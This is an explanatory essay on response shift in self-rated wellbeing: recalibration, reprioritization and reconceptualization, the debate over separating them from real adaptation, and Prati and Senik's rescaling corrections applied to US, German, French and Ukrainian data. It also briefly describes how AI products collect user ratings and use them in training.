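# Response shift in self-reported wellbeing and AI systems optimized on user reports

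## What a wellbeing rating means and how its meaning can change

Response shift is a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. When it occurs, real changes in what the person is rating do not fully explain the changes in their scores. Health researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in patients who rate their own pain, fatigue or quality of life over the course of an illness. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a person who rates their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The person then has renal colic, the acute pain that a kidney stone typically causes, and learns what very bad pain is like. When asked about their back again, the person rates the pain 3, even though it hurts exactly as much as before.

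A doctor who saw only the two scores would record a two-point improvement and might credit it to whatever treatment the patient was having at the time. But the patient answered honestly both times, and each answer was right by the standard the patient held when giving it.

### What a self-rating requires

To rate something, a person needs a scale and an idea of what its points stand for. Researchers call the thing a questionnaire is meant to measure, such as pain or quality of life, the target construct, as distinct from the score the questionnaire yields. When the construct is wellbeing, nobody can directly observe its actual level (the latent wellbeing), so researchers ask people to rate it. The printed scale looks the same every time, but the idea of what its points mean, called the internal standard, exists only in the respondent's head. An engineer can check a thermometer against a reference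 instrument of known accuracy, but self-reports have no such instrument, as Vanier and colleagues point out, and respondents serve as their own reference.

Some questions depend on this standard more than others. The answer to "How many flights of stairs did you climb yesterday?" depends on it very little, but people answer "How difficult is it to walk up a flight of stairs?", an example from Vanier and colleagues, by criteria that differ from person to person. Many patient-reported outcome measures, the questionnaires on which patients rate their own health, symptoms or quality of life, consist largely of questions of the second kind. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* says response shift matters most in such self-evaluations, in which people rate experience as good or bad against an internal standard.

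In *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal*, Rapkin and Schwartz divide the process of answering a broad question such as "How is your quality of life?" into four steps. The respondent first decides which parts of life the question is about, then recalls particular experiences from those parts, perhaps the recent ones, or only the times when pain got in the way of something. The respondent then compares each experience with a standard, which could be the worst pain they have ever had or what the doctor told them to expect. Finally, they combine these judgements into one answer, giving some more weight than others. Any of these steps can differ between two patients, or change over time for the same patient.

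Subtracting one rating from another makes sense only if both come from the same measure, or share what Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980) call a common metric in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*. For self-ratings, this means the person's internal standard must stay the same between the two ratings. If the standard shifted, the difference between the ratings includes both that shift and any real change, and we cannot separate the two from the ratings alone.

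A standard can also move in more than one way. Bedeian and colleagues described the movement with a straight line,

Y = a + bX,

where X is a person's first rating of something that has stayed the same and Y is the second. (They fitted the line to employees' ratings of an ideal workplace, reasoning that an ideal cannot improve or get worse in the way that actual conditions can.) When a is 0 and b is 1, the standard has held. When b is 1 and a is anything else, every rating has slid up or down by the same amount. When b differs from 1, the distances between the points of the scale have stretched or shrunk. The back pain patient's two answers fit either kind of movement: a slide of two points turns 5 into 3, and so does a shrinkage of every rating to 0.6 of its old value. To tell them apart one would need the patient's rating of something else, say a mild headache that used to be a 2. The slide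 would take it to 0 and the shrinkage to 1.2.

A control group does not remove the problem. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but a treatment that changes people's standards changes them only in the treated group. Howard (1980) warned in *Response-Shift Bias* that even true experiments can give invalid results when the treatment changes the standard subjects use to rate themselves.

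### Where the idea came from

The concept of response shift began in management research and reached medicine late. Researchers wanted to know how to tell whether a programme meant to improve an organisation had worked, using employees' own ratings from before and after. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three types of change that such ratings could contain. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) reprints the definitions. Alpha change is a change in the level of some state, while the measuring instrument and the concept stay constant. In beta change, respondents have recalibrated some of the intervals on the scale. Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept itself, "a major change in the perspective or frame-of-reference" through which people see it.

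In a workplace example from Bedeian and colleagues, an employee shows beta change by rating a behaviour 2 on one occasion and the identical behaviour 3 on the next. Their example of gamma change is "peer leadership", a phrase that may mean something quite different to employees once a programme has taught them about it. Comparing ratings from before and after the programme is then virtually meaningless. But they note that the change of meaning may be the programme's purpose, as when a company has its managers evaluate subordinates on peer leadership and wants all the managers to understand it in the same way.

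According to Vanier, in *Extant Definitions and Models of Response Shift*, Golembiewski held that researchers had to rule out gamma and beta change before reading a difference in scores as alpha change. The 1976 paper compared the statistical structure of employees' answers before and after, and treated a poor match as a sign of gamma change, beta change or both. But Schmitt and colleagues quote Golembiewski and Billingsley admitting in 1980 that they still could not specify what would count as beta change under that procedure.

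The term "response shift" has a separate origin, in a training evaluation that Howard and colleagues published in 1979. *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes the study. An Air Force programme taught communication skills to make participants less dogmatic. Participants rated their own dogmatism before and after the workshop, and the ratings went up, so the workshop seemed to have done harm. In interviews, though, participants described it as beneficial, and it emerged that they had changed their minds about how dogmatic they had been to begin with. Howard and colleagues concluded that the workshop had given participants more insight into their own dogmatism, which led them to rate themselves by a stricter standard afterwards.

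They ran the workshop again with two groups. One group rated its dogmatism before and after the workshop and showed no difference. The other rated its earlier dogmatism only afterwards, by the standards it held by then, which researchers now call a then-test. In that group, 71 percent reported that they had become less dogmatic. Both groups gave similar ratings of their dogmatism after the workshop, so the results differed because the groups rated their earlier dogmatism differently.

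People who have attended a workshop have some reason to believe that it changed them, so their reports that it did are weak evidence. Vanier and colleagues describe the general worry that people who expected to gain a skill, but did not, may come to believe that they used to be worse at it. A later study in Howard's series is more persuasive because it used outside observers. Students on a semester-long course in helping skills held half-hour interviews with volunteer clients before and after the course. Judges rated the interviews and found that the students had improved significantly. The students' own before-and-after ratings showed no overall effect, most likely because their standard for good helping rose along with their skill.

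In the early 1990s, Breetvelt and Van Dam noticed that patients with cancer and other diseases kept reporting about as much happiness and quality of life as healthy people, and no more anxiety or depression, despite their physical complaints. This surprised the people caring for them. Breetvelt and Van Dam suggested that patients who adapt to a disease may change the standard by which they rate their wellbeing, which would make their scores incomparable both with their own earlier scores and with those of healthy people. The commentary *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* credits the two with being the first to link such findings to Howard's concept. Rapkin and Schwartz cite further findings of this kind, including several studies in which relatives and care providers rated patients' quality of life lower than the patients did. These findings don't prove that patients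 changed their standard, since they may feel better than outsiders suppose. Researchers still dispute how much of the pattern each explanation accounts for.

### Three kinds of response shift

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, combined the management and training literatures and applied them to the study of patients. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of one's self-evaluation that results from a change in internal standards, in values, or in how one conceptualizes the thing being rated. The review *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* reports that other definitions proposed since then all draw on this one.

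Recalibration is a change in the internal standard against which a person rates. It corresponds to Golembiewski's beta change and to what Howard saw in the dogmatism workshop. In the back pain case, only the standard changed and the pain stayed the same, but recalibration can also occur alongside real change. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* contains an illustrative conversation between a clinician and a patient, Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking at both scores, Bill decides that the 8 should have been a 6 by his current standard. One point of the three-point drop is therefore relief as he now judges it, and the other two come from the change in his standard.

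Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of life counts in the overall rating. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a car crash that leaves someone with permanent motor deficits, after which good relationships may come to matter more for that person's quality of life than physical functioning does. Suppose that before the crash the person would rate physical functioning and social life 8 each and weight them equally, for an overall 8. The crash lowers physical functioning to 3. With the old weights, the overall rating would fall to 5.5, but if social life now carries four fifths of the weight, it falls only to 7. The overall rating drops by 1 point instead of 2.5, even though the person's standards for judging each component have not changed and both component ratings are accurate.

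In reconceptualization, a person's idea of what they are rating changes. For example, someone who used to think of exhaustion as a physical matter may come to regard it as part of mental health after going through a depressive disorder. Their later rating of "mental health" then includes more than their earlier one did. The person has in effect answered two different questions, and adjusting the scale will not make the answers comparable.

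Reprioritization and reconceptualization are hard to tell apart. If a person who ignored exhaustion when rating their mental health begins to count it, one could say that their concept of mental health has changed or that the weight they give exhaustion has risen from zero. Golembiewski had classed both as gamma change, and Sprangers and Schwartz separated them mainly to draw attention to the role of values. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of patients, found that the two commonly occurred together. Recalibration was easier to distinguish, because patients showed it by comparing their present state with an earlier one or with people in poorer health. However, the synthesis sorted patients' remarks into categories taken from the theory, so it is not independent evidence that people's thinking divides into these categories.

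### The 1999 model

Sprangers and Schwartz also proposed a causal model of response shift. It starts with a catalyst, which in the original version is a change in the person's health. The catalyst triggers mechanisms, meaning the things people do, think and feel to accommodate the change. Which mechanisms a person uses depends partly on antecedents, the fairly stable characteristics they already had, such as personality, expectations, social background and spiritual identity. The mechanisms may produce a response shift, which affects the person's perceived quality of life.

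For the survivor of the car crash, the lasting injury is the catalyst. If she is even-tempered and has good friends, she might respond by comparing herself with patients on the ward who came off worse, and by replacing the goal of running again with one she can reach. Both are mechanisms in the model. Over some months, they may lower her standard for good mobility, or lead her to give her family more weight and her legs less when she judges her life overall. If she still finds her quality of life poor, she may begin the process again or try other ways of coping. Sprangers and Schwartz drew this as a feedback loop that serves to maintain or improve perceived quality of life, and used it to explain how ratings can stay level while health declines.

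Later versions broadened what counts as a catalyst. Rapkin and Schwartz include treatments, other life events and the vicarious experience of someone else's illness. For Vanier and colleagues, the catalyst can also be experience that builds up over time, without any single event.

Rapkin and Schwartz acknowledged in 2004 that the 1999 model, which Schwartz had co-written, is partly circular. In that model, reordering one's goals is a mechanism that produces response shift, and a change in values is a response shift. But a researcher might well measure both with the same questions, and then the supposed cause and effect would be the same thing. To address this, Rapkin and Schwartz described response shift as a change in the four steps of answering a question. Reconceptualization corresponds to a change in which parts of life the respondent considers relevant, reprioritization to a change in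 which experiences the respondent samples or how the respondent weighs them, and recalibration to a change in the standard of comparison. This at least gives researchers something to measure apart from the coping that precedes the shift and the score that follows it.

### User reports in AI products

Companies that offer AI products also collect self-evaluations. A user can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer, give a conversation one to five stars, fill in a satisfaction survey after a month of use, or record a mood in the daily check-in of a wellbeing app. The term "user report" covers all of these, whether they rate the service or the user's own state, and also includes life-satisfaction scores. Developers can use such reports to train a system. One common method is to train a second model (a reward model) on past answers and their user ratings so that it can predict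 the rating of a new answer, and then adjust the system by reinforcement learning until its answers earn higher predicted ratings. A simpler method is to train the system further on the conversations that users rated well. Developers can also use reports to choose between finished versions of a product. They give each version to a different group of users, usually at random, and keep the one with the highest average rating or survey score.

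## Changed wellbeing or changed use of the scale

Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10, loses the use of his legs in an accident, and three years later rates his life 7 again. One explanation is that he feels as well as he used to, because he has got used to the wheelchair, found other things to do and mostly stopped minding what he cannot do. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, a real return of feeling towards its earlier level. The other explanation is that he feels worse than before but rates more generously, because his standard for a 10 has dropped. In that case, his latent wellbeing has fallen even though his rating is the same.

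Good changes raise the same question. If someone's income doubles and their rating stays at 7, they may have grown used to the money, or they may be happier but now hold a higher standard for each rating. Both can happen at once, in any proportion, and anyone who acts on the ratings needs to know that proportion. If the man adapted after his accident, it did little lasting damage to how he feels, but if he now uses the scale differently, the damage continues and nobody records it.

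### The dispute over the term

In 2010 Ubel, Peeters and Smith argued that health researchers had blurred this distinction by using the term "response shift" for both sides of it. They described two imaginary patients. The first, as in the back pain case, is a woman with a leg wound who gives the same pain a lower score after a bout of kidney stones. The second is a paraplegic man whose quality-of-life score rises over time as he turns his attention to what he can still do and comes to value spirituality, which had been irrelevant to him just before his accident. In their view his score, unlike hers, may be correct, because his new values have given him a good quality of life. They proposed replacing "response shift" with "scale recalibration" for cases like hers and "adaptation" for cases like his.

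Sprangers and Schwartz, who wrote the 1999 definition, agreed that the term covered distinct things. In 2005 they had complained that it was becoming a buzzword for any finding researchers could not explain. They did not doubt that the paraplegic man felt better, but they denied that his rising scores showed true change in the strict sense used in psychological measurement, where the construct being measured must stay the same. Spirituality counted towards his later score but not his earlier one, so the difference between the two is hard to interpret even though he is sincerely content. They added that this matters only when someone compares scores, and that they would take a single high score at face value. They rejected the suggestion that they distrusted happy patients.

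They also thought the proposed replacements would cause new confusion. They saw adaptation as a process a person goes through and recalibration as one of its possible results, so sorting cases into one or the other would be like sorting people into those who exercise and those who are fit. Their own example was a man with prostate cancer who is downhearted at the start of radiotherapy and then meets patients who are doing much worse. His mood improves a little, and he also begins to rate it by a more lenient standard. They preferred to keep the term and say each time which of its three kinds they meant.

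Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, also wanted to keep the term, because researchers knew it and it had already changed how they thought about measuring quality of life over time. He saw the dispute as a chance to make the language more precise and improve studies, for instance by choosing concepts, questionnaires and patient groups with response shift in mind from the start.

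The name survived. On the substance, though, later definitions moved towards the separation that Ubel and his co-authors had asked for.

### The definitions applied to one patient

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian 2021) retells a short exchange with a cancer patient that is a good test case for this distinction. Early in his chemotherapy, a questionnaire asked the man whether his health limited him in his hobbies. He said that his hobby was gardening, that it had become very difficult, and answered "quite a bit". Four weeks later he said that gardening was no longer possible and that he was reading at the moment. This time he answered "a little", so his reported limitation had eased over the same weeks in which he had to give up gardening.

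This is response shift by the 1999 definition, because the meaning of his self-evaluation has changed. "Hobbies" used to mean gardening to him and now means reading, which is a reconceptualization. Applying the definition doesn't require working out what his score should have been.

Under the definition Rapkin and Schwartz gave in 2004, the researcher first predicts how the answer should change, given standard influences such as the patient's age, illness and treatment. For a man whose chemotherapy is wearing him down, the prediction might be a move from "quite a bit" to "very much", but he moved the other way. Response shift is the part of this gap that can be explained by changes in appraisal, meaning the steps by which he arrives at an answer. He has begun to base his answer on a different activity, so his case counts as response shift. The weakness of this definition is that the result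 depends on the prediction. A researcher who leaves out an important influence gets a larger gap and may then attribute too much of it to appraisal.

Oort began with a condition from measurement theory called conditional independence. If a questionnaire measures only its target construct, nothing else about a person should help us predict their score once we know their level of that construct. Bathroom scales meet this condition if everyone who weighs 70 kilos gets the same reading, whatever their age or mood. According to Vanier and colleagues, Oort treated response shift in 2005 as a special case in which this condition fails. Four years later, he and his colleagues distinguished two perspectives. From the measurement perspective, response shift occurs when the score does not fully reflect how the construct has changed. From the conceptual perspective, it occurs when the construct itself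 has changed for reasons beyond the accepted ones, such as a patient's way of coping. If the gardener has learned to enjoy his leisure again and really is less limited, response shift has occurred only from the conceptual perspective. If he is as limited as before but is answering about something else, it has occurred from the measurement perspective.

Vanier and colleagues, with Oort among them, kept only the measurement perspective. They define response shift as the effect that occurs when target change, meaning change in the construct, does not fully explain observed change, meaning change in the score. In symbols, there is response shift if

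ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables),

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are probability distributions and the bar means "given". Imagine a group of patients whose quality of life has changed by exactly the same amount. If those who now compare themselves with sicker people still show a different change in score from those who don't, something besides quality of life is moving the scores.

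Under this definition, coping can affect the second score in two ways. It can raise the score by improving the patient's quality of life, or it can change how the patient answers, over and above any change in quality of life. Vanier and colleagues count only the second of these as response shift. A sudden event can also affect the answer directly, for example when someone fills in a questionnaire right after a near miss on the road.

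A gap between score and construct can have other causes, such as a patient's wish to please the surgeon. In *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023) therefore required that target change cannot account for the effect *because* the meaning of the evaluation has changed. They also widened the definition from self-evaluations to any subjective evaluation, such as a relative's rating of a patient or a judgement of a work of art. By the same reasoning, it should cover a customer's rating of a service. They advised against describing a therapy as designed to bring about response shift. A mindfulness course aims to help people cope with fatigue, which is adaptation, and it may do so without changing what the points on the fatigue scale mean.

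Sprangers had now co-written a definition under which a patient can adapt, feel better and report it without any response shift, which conceded much of what Ubel, Peeters and Smith wanted. The definition still does not settle the gardener's case, which depends on what the question was supposed to measure. If it was his ability to pursue the hobbies he had before he fell ill, the limitation grew while his score improved, and this is response shift. If it was his ability to enjoy whatever leisure he now wants, he may really be less limited, in which case the score is right. The same difficulty arises with the paraplegic man's spirituality, but not with the woman's leg wound, where everyone agrees that the question is meant to measure pain. So before anyone can say that a change of values has distorted a wellbeing score, they have to decide whether the person's earlier or present values define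 wellbeing.

### The hedonic treadmill and rescaling

Economists encountered the problem in national data. Richard Easterlin observed that average reported happiness stays roughly level over decades of economic growth, even though richer people and richer countries report more happiness at any one time. Some economists dispute this finding, known as the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin also noticed that people generally say they were less happy in the past than they are now, although surveys from that time show about the same average.

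Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, write the two explanations as a pair of equations. Let c stand for a person's circumstances, such as income, and a for the person's aspirations. Latent wellbeing is h, and f is the reporting function, the rule by which the person turns latent wellbeing into a number on the scale. LS is the life satisfaction that the person reports. The two explanations are then

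hedonic treadmill: LS = f(h(c, a))

rescaling: LS = f(h(c), a)

The two accounts differ only in whether aspirations affect the feeling or the rating. In the treadmill account, they affect the feeling. If a pay rise lifts aspirations as much as it lifts income, the person ends up feeling no better, and an unchanged rating of 7 is accurate. In the rescaling account, feeling depends only on circumstances. The pay rise makes the person happier, but their higher aspirations make them grade that happiness more strictly, so the rating stays at 7.

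Each explanation can also account for why people now give their past wellbeing low ratings. Easterlin thought that people looking back recall their smaller income and judge it by today's aspirations, instead of recalling how they felt. The rescaling view is that they remember the feeling roughly correctly but rate it on today's stricter scale.

Prati and Senik then give the reporting function a definite form. They assume that people put the worst life they consider possible at 0 and the best at 10, with equal steps between. This gives

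LS = (h − k) / d,

where k is the level of latent wellbeing that now corresponds to 0, and d is the amount of latent wellbeing that one step of the scale covers. The first survey serves as the yardstick, with k = 0 and d = 1. If both ends of the scale later move up by 2, then k = 2, and a person with a latent wellbeing of 8 reports 6. If the bottom stays in place and the top rises from 10 to 11, then d = 1.1, and the same person reports 7.3. The first movement is a shift and the second a stretch, the same two movements that Bedeian and colleagues had described for ratings at work.

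We cannot determine which explanation is right from ratings of the present. Each survey after the first adds one number, LS, and three unknowns, h, k and d, so more years of data do not help. More respondents don't help either. Two successive ratings of 7 fit equally well if wellbeing and the scale have both stayed the same, if latent wellbeing has risen to 8 and the scale has shifted up by 1, or if latent wellbeing has dropped to 6 and the scale has shifted down by 1.

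### Adding a rating of the past

Prati and Senik use a second rating, in which people say how satisfied they were at the time of the last survey. This is close to the then-test that Howard used in the dogmatism workshop. Suppose someone reports 7 in year one and 7 in year two, and in year two rates year one as 6. Both year-two answers use the year-two scale, so we can compare them. The 7 given in year one and the 6 given in hindsight describe the same state on different scales, so if memory is accurate, the difference between them shows how the scale has moved.

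- If the scale only shifted, d stays at 1 and 7 − k = 6, so k = 1. A report of 7 in year two then means a latent wellbeing of 7 + 1 = 8.
- If the scale only stretched, k stays at 0 and 7/d = 6, so d = 7/6. A report of 7 then means 7 × 7/6, or about 8.2.
- On the treadmill reading, nothing improved. Both 7s are accurate, and the 6 tells us how the person would feel today if they still had last year's circumstances.

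The three numbers are consistent with all of these, so a rating of the past cannot show whether rescaling happened. If we assume that rescaling, and not the treadmill, explains the pattern, we can use the rating to calculate how large the rescaling was. Prati and Senik acknowledge this and say they cannot exclude either process.

If both ends of the scale moved, the answer usually lies between the two corrected figures, but for a person who feels better, this holds only if their idea of the worst possible life has not sunk. If it had sunk to −1 in the example while the top rose, latent wellbeing would be 8.3, above both figures. When Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans how their ideas of the best and worst possible life had changed over five years, 18 percent said that the best had gone up and the worst had gone down, the most common answer after "no change" at both ends, which 30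 percent gave.

The calculation also needs a correction for memory. The same Americans rated their lives twice, two weeks apart, and the second time they also rated how their lives had been two weeks earlier. On average, the recalled rating was 0.12 points lower than the original. Prati and Senik assume that nobody's scale changes much in two weeks, so they treat the 0.12 as memory error and subtract it from every gap between an original rating and a recalled one. In the example, this lowers the figures to about 7.9 for a shift and 8.0 for a stretch.

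The method works only if the average recall error is as large over five years as over two weeks. Prati and Senik support this assumption with an experiment on how well people recall their income bracket. That result may not carry over to wellbeing, because many people believe that life gets better over time. This belief would lower their rating of how they felt five years ago more than their rating of how they felt two weeks ago, and the method would count the extra drop as rescaling.

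### The United States, the pandemic and Ukraine

Since 1959, American pollsters have used a "ladder" question, in which the top rung is the best possible life for you and the bottom rung is the worst. Respondents say which rung they are on now and which they were on five years ago. Prati and Senik collected the answers up to 2008 and averaged them over ten five-year periods. In 1959–63, Americans rated their current lives at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68, they rated their lives five years earlier at 5.92. The gap is 0.67, or 0.55 after the memory correction, so on the shift-only assumption the scale moved up by 0.55 between the two periods. On the same assumption, the shifts between all ten periods add up to more than 5 points.

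The table lists the reported and corrected averages. A corrected figure can exceed 10 because it extends the scale of a base year (1959 for the United States, 2022 for Germany, 2016 for France and 2018 for Ukraine).

| Country | Periods compared | Average reported | Corrected, if the scale only shifted | Corrected, if it only stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1959–63 and 2004–08 | 6.59, then 7.11 | 6.59, then 12.68 | 6.59, then 17.21 |
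| Germany | 2019 and 2020 | 7.61, then 7.69 | 7.30, then 6.71 | 7.30, then 6.71 |
| France | 2019 and 2020 | 6.60, then 6.72 | 6.72, then 6.61 | 6.72, then 6.61 |
| Ukraine | 2018 and 2023 | 4.66, then 4.67 | 4.66, then 2.66 | 4.66, then 3.26 |

On these figures, American wellbeing nearly doubled or grew to 2.6 times its starting level over the half-century, while income per head almost tripled. The reported average rose by only about half a point, and Prati and Senik warn against reading much into that because the rises coincide with changes from one survey series to another.

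The correction accumulates, so any mistake in it does too. Prati and Senik reran the analysis with a memory error of up to 0.6, five times their estimate, and still found an increase. Calculated from their averages, however, the shift-only rise drops from about 6 points to just under 2. The assumed memory error therefore greatly affects the size of the American result, but its direction is fairly robust to that assumption.

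In Germany, average reported life satisfaction was slightly higher in 2020, a year of pandemic lockdowns, than in the three years before. But when members of a German panel looked back in 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58 and each year from 2017 to 2019 above 7.1. Prati and Senik conclude that wellbeing fell in 2020 and that people rated their lives more generously that year because the best life available to them had become worse. People in 2022 may also have remembered the lockdowns better than their own feelings at the time.

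The French survey allows a check on this, because it asked about the previous year during the pandemic. If the French felt worse in 2020 than in 2019, they should have rated 2019 higher when they used the same scale for both. In 2020, they rated both years 6.72. The corrected French figures show a small fall only because of the memory correction of 0.12, which is about the size of the fall. Respondents did not rate 2020 lower until 2021, when they gave it 5.96. This fits the idea that 2020 seemed worse in hindsight at least as well as it fits a change of scale during 2020.

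The gap is far larger in Ukraine. Average ratings in 2023, the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion, were practically the same as in 2018. But Ukrainians surveyed in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, nearly 2 points above the average reported in 2018. If they only rescaled, their wellbeing fell by 1.4 to 2 points. It is hard to believe that they only adapted and felt no worse in the middle of a war than before it. The estimate is rough, since the two surveys reached different people and millions left the country in between. Prati and Senik also advise against using the 0.12 correction outside Western countries, because a similar two-week comparison in South Africa gave an error of more than 0.4. A larger error of that kind would mean that Ukrainians' wellbeing fell more than estimated, while nostalgia for peacetime would mean that it fell less.

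They also tested whether the corrected measure tracks life events more closely than plain ratings do. Among 990 people in Britain, events such as a new job, a debt paid off or a new partner explained about 3 percent of the variation in one-year changes for plain ratings and 10 to 11 percent for the corrected measure. In German data from the 1980s, the figures were 1.1 percent for plain ratings and 1.5 to 2.2 percent for corrected ones. This improvement is not evidence for rescaling over the treadmill, however, because the corrected measure rests on how people compare last year with this year in a single interview. If they judge last year by its circumstances, as Easterlin supposed, the comparison will follow the events of the year.

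Evidence from prediction is more informative. In the German data, a rise in the corrected measure was associated with a higher chance of marrying in the following year, while a rise in plain ratings was not reliably associated with it. People's comparisons of now and then seem to contain information that their ratings of the present leave out. The results for births are less stable. Plain ratings fell after the birth of a child and the stretch-only measure rose, but with the largest memory correction that Prati and Senik tried, the corrected effect was also negative.

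Taking the plain ratings at face value requires assuming that people don't rescale, and taking the corrected index at face value requires assuming that they don't adapt. The researchers call both assumptions implausibly extreme. They think it equally unlikely that American happiness more than doubled and that it stayed flat.

### How steadily people use a scale

Fabian thinks researchers underestimate the problem of rescaling, which he calls "scale norming". His leading example is a study by Stillman and colleagues of Tongans who entered a lottery for New Zealand visas. A few years later, winners who had migrated placed themselves no higher on a ladder from "poorest" to "rich" than losers who had stayed in Tonga, even though the winners' real incomes were higher. The same migrants placed themselves 0.75 rungs lower when asked about their last days in Tonga than when asked about the present.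 The example is useful because researchers can check incomes. People can get used to a higher income and stop enjoying it, but their income is still higher, so if the migrants placed themselves no higher than the losers, their idea of what counts as rich must have changed.

Fabian also describes a third possibility, which the two equations leave out. During a lockdown, a person may make a habit of being grateful for good health instead of regretting the closed gym. This lowers their standard, which makes them actually feel better. He calls this a reference-point shift. In the notation above, a would appear in both the feeling and the report. Correcting their rating for the lower standard would remove a real gain along with the change of scale.

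To show that poor memory cannot explain everything, Fabian surveyed 278 students and 1,050 Australians. Respondents drew a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their present life satisfaction with a number and gave the number they thought they would have chosen ten years earlier. Forgetting should affect the line and the past rating alike, so Fabian looked for people whose line and numbers disagreed. He found 82 whose line rose or fell a long way while their two numbers differed by at most one point. Another 98 had numbers that moved in the opposite direction to their line. These two groups make up 13.6 percent of the sample.

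This evidence is suggestive at best. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the survey did not measure whether anyone's scale changed over time. Fabian acknowledges that some of the mismatches may come from carelessness, or from people who need a great improvement before they will move up a point. His practical warning depends more on reasoning than on the survey. If some improvements cause more rescaling than others, a government that compares policies by their effect on life satisfaction will undervalue the policies that raise people's standards most.

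Michael Plant, a philosopher at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, reaches the opposite practical conclusion. He argues that people who answer a survey are trying to make themselves understood. The survey doesn't define a 10, so they choose the meaning they expect others to choose, just as two strangers who must meet in New York without arranging a time or place might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. He thinks the obvious choice is a scale with equal steps that runs from the unhappiest people really get to the happiest. Repeatedly changing the scale would defeat the purpose of answering, so Plant expects people to do it only after something both extreme and unexpected. The woman with kidney stones would be such a case, but he believes most people go through few events like that.

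Plant supports this by pointing out that reported life satisfaction tends to recover after bereavement, but much less after unemployment or disability. If people changed how they used the scale after every major event, their ratings should recover from all of them. He also cites earlier work by Prati and Senik in which members of a German panel picked, from nine simple graphs, the one that best matched the course of their life satisfaction. The ratings they had given over the years roughly followed the shape they picked. If their scales had changed much over those years, their memories would have to be wrong in just the way needed to produce this match. Yet the same study found that satisfied people overstate how much their lives have improved, and Plant admits that he cannot fully reconcile the two results.

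Plant also cites evidence that people who moved to Canada from over a hundred countries reported about the same life satisfaction as other Canadians, wherever they came from. He infers that they all used the same scale to begin with and that life in Canada made them about equally satisfied. The Tongan case suggests another explanation, that newcomers adopt the standards of the place they move to. Plant considers this unlikely, because the averages would match only if newcomers adopted those standards completely.

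Plant calls his conclusion tentative and the evidence thin in places, and recommends treating the scales as comparable until someone shows otherwise. His argument is strongest for an individual over a few years. If one person's idea of a 10 drifts away from everyone else's, wanting to be understood gives them a reason to correct it. But if the shared idea of a good life changes, people who want to be understood will change how they use the scale to match. Plant's cooperative respondents would therefore all rescale together over fifty years of economic growth or in a country at war.

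## What happens to ratings after illness, injury and treatment

In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, and 22 controls from the same area. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, while the controls rated theirs at 3.82. The researchers were surprised that the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale, and that the lottery winners, at 4.00, were not reliably happier than the controls. Their paper, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, is the usual source for the claim that people who lose the use of their legs are soon as happy as everyone else, although the victims in the study rated themselves less happy than the controls did.

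The study could not show that the accident victims had adapted, because it had no happiness ratings from before their accidents. Looking back, the victims rated their earlier happiness at 4.41, while the controls rated their own past happiness at 3.32. People who have serious accidents may have been unusually happy beforehand, but Brickman and his co-authors thought it more likely that the accident had made the past look better.

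Researchers can see adaptation only by following the same people from before the injury. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) did this in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, using a British survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. Ratings dropped when people became disabled and then partly recovered. Oswald and Powdthavee estimated that people regained about 30 percent of the drop after a severe disability and about 50 percent after a moderate one, and they described these figures as illustrative.

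So ratings recover, though not completely, and as with any ratings of the present, either the treadmill or rescaling could explain the recovery.

### The disability paradox

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good, although outsiders tend to expect them to be bad. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) called this the disability paradox. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and more than half of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

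One possible explanation is that the outsiders are wrong. A healthy person who imagines life in a wheelchair thinks about the stairs and lost sports, and forgets that most of the day would still go to work, meals, television and family. Or the disabled person may have adapted in ways an outsider can't foresee. The two may also mean different things by "good". More than one of these explanations could be true.

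One way to separate them is to ask people about their mood at random moments of the day. People can answer "How do you feel right now?" without choosing and weighing parts of their life, as they must for "How is your quality of life?" For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 patients with kidney failure and 49 healthy people. The patients spent hours each week attached to a machine that cleaned their blood. For a week, the computers prompted everyone at intervals to rate their mood. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were in a worse mood than the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much less happy than the patients reported.

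This is better evidence for real adaptation than a global rating, but it isn't conclusive. Momentary questions leave little room for reprioritization, but people still answer them by an internal standard. Someone who has been through kidney failure may have a new idea of what a very bad mood is, and so rate an ordinary afternoon higher. With 49 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest difference. And a person can be in a good mood most of the time and still think their life has gone badly.

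### How often researchers find response shift

Health researchers have looked for response shift directly in many groups of patients. In 2023, Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed the quantitative studies published up to the end of 2020 in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. Of 150 studies, 130 (87 percent) reported response shift. But the studies tested for 4,868 separate effects and found only 793 (16.3 percent).

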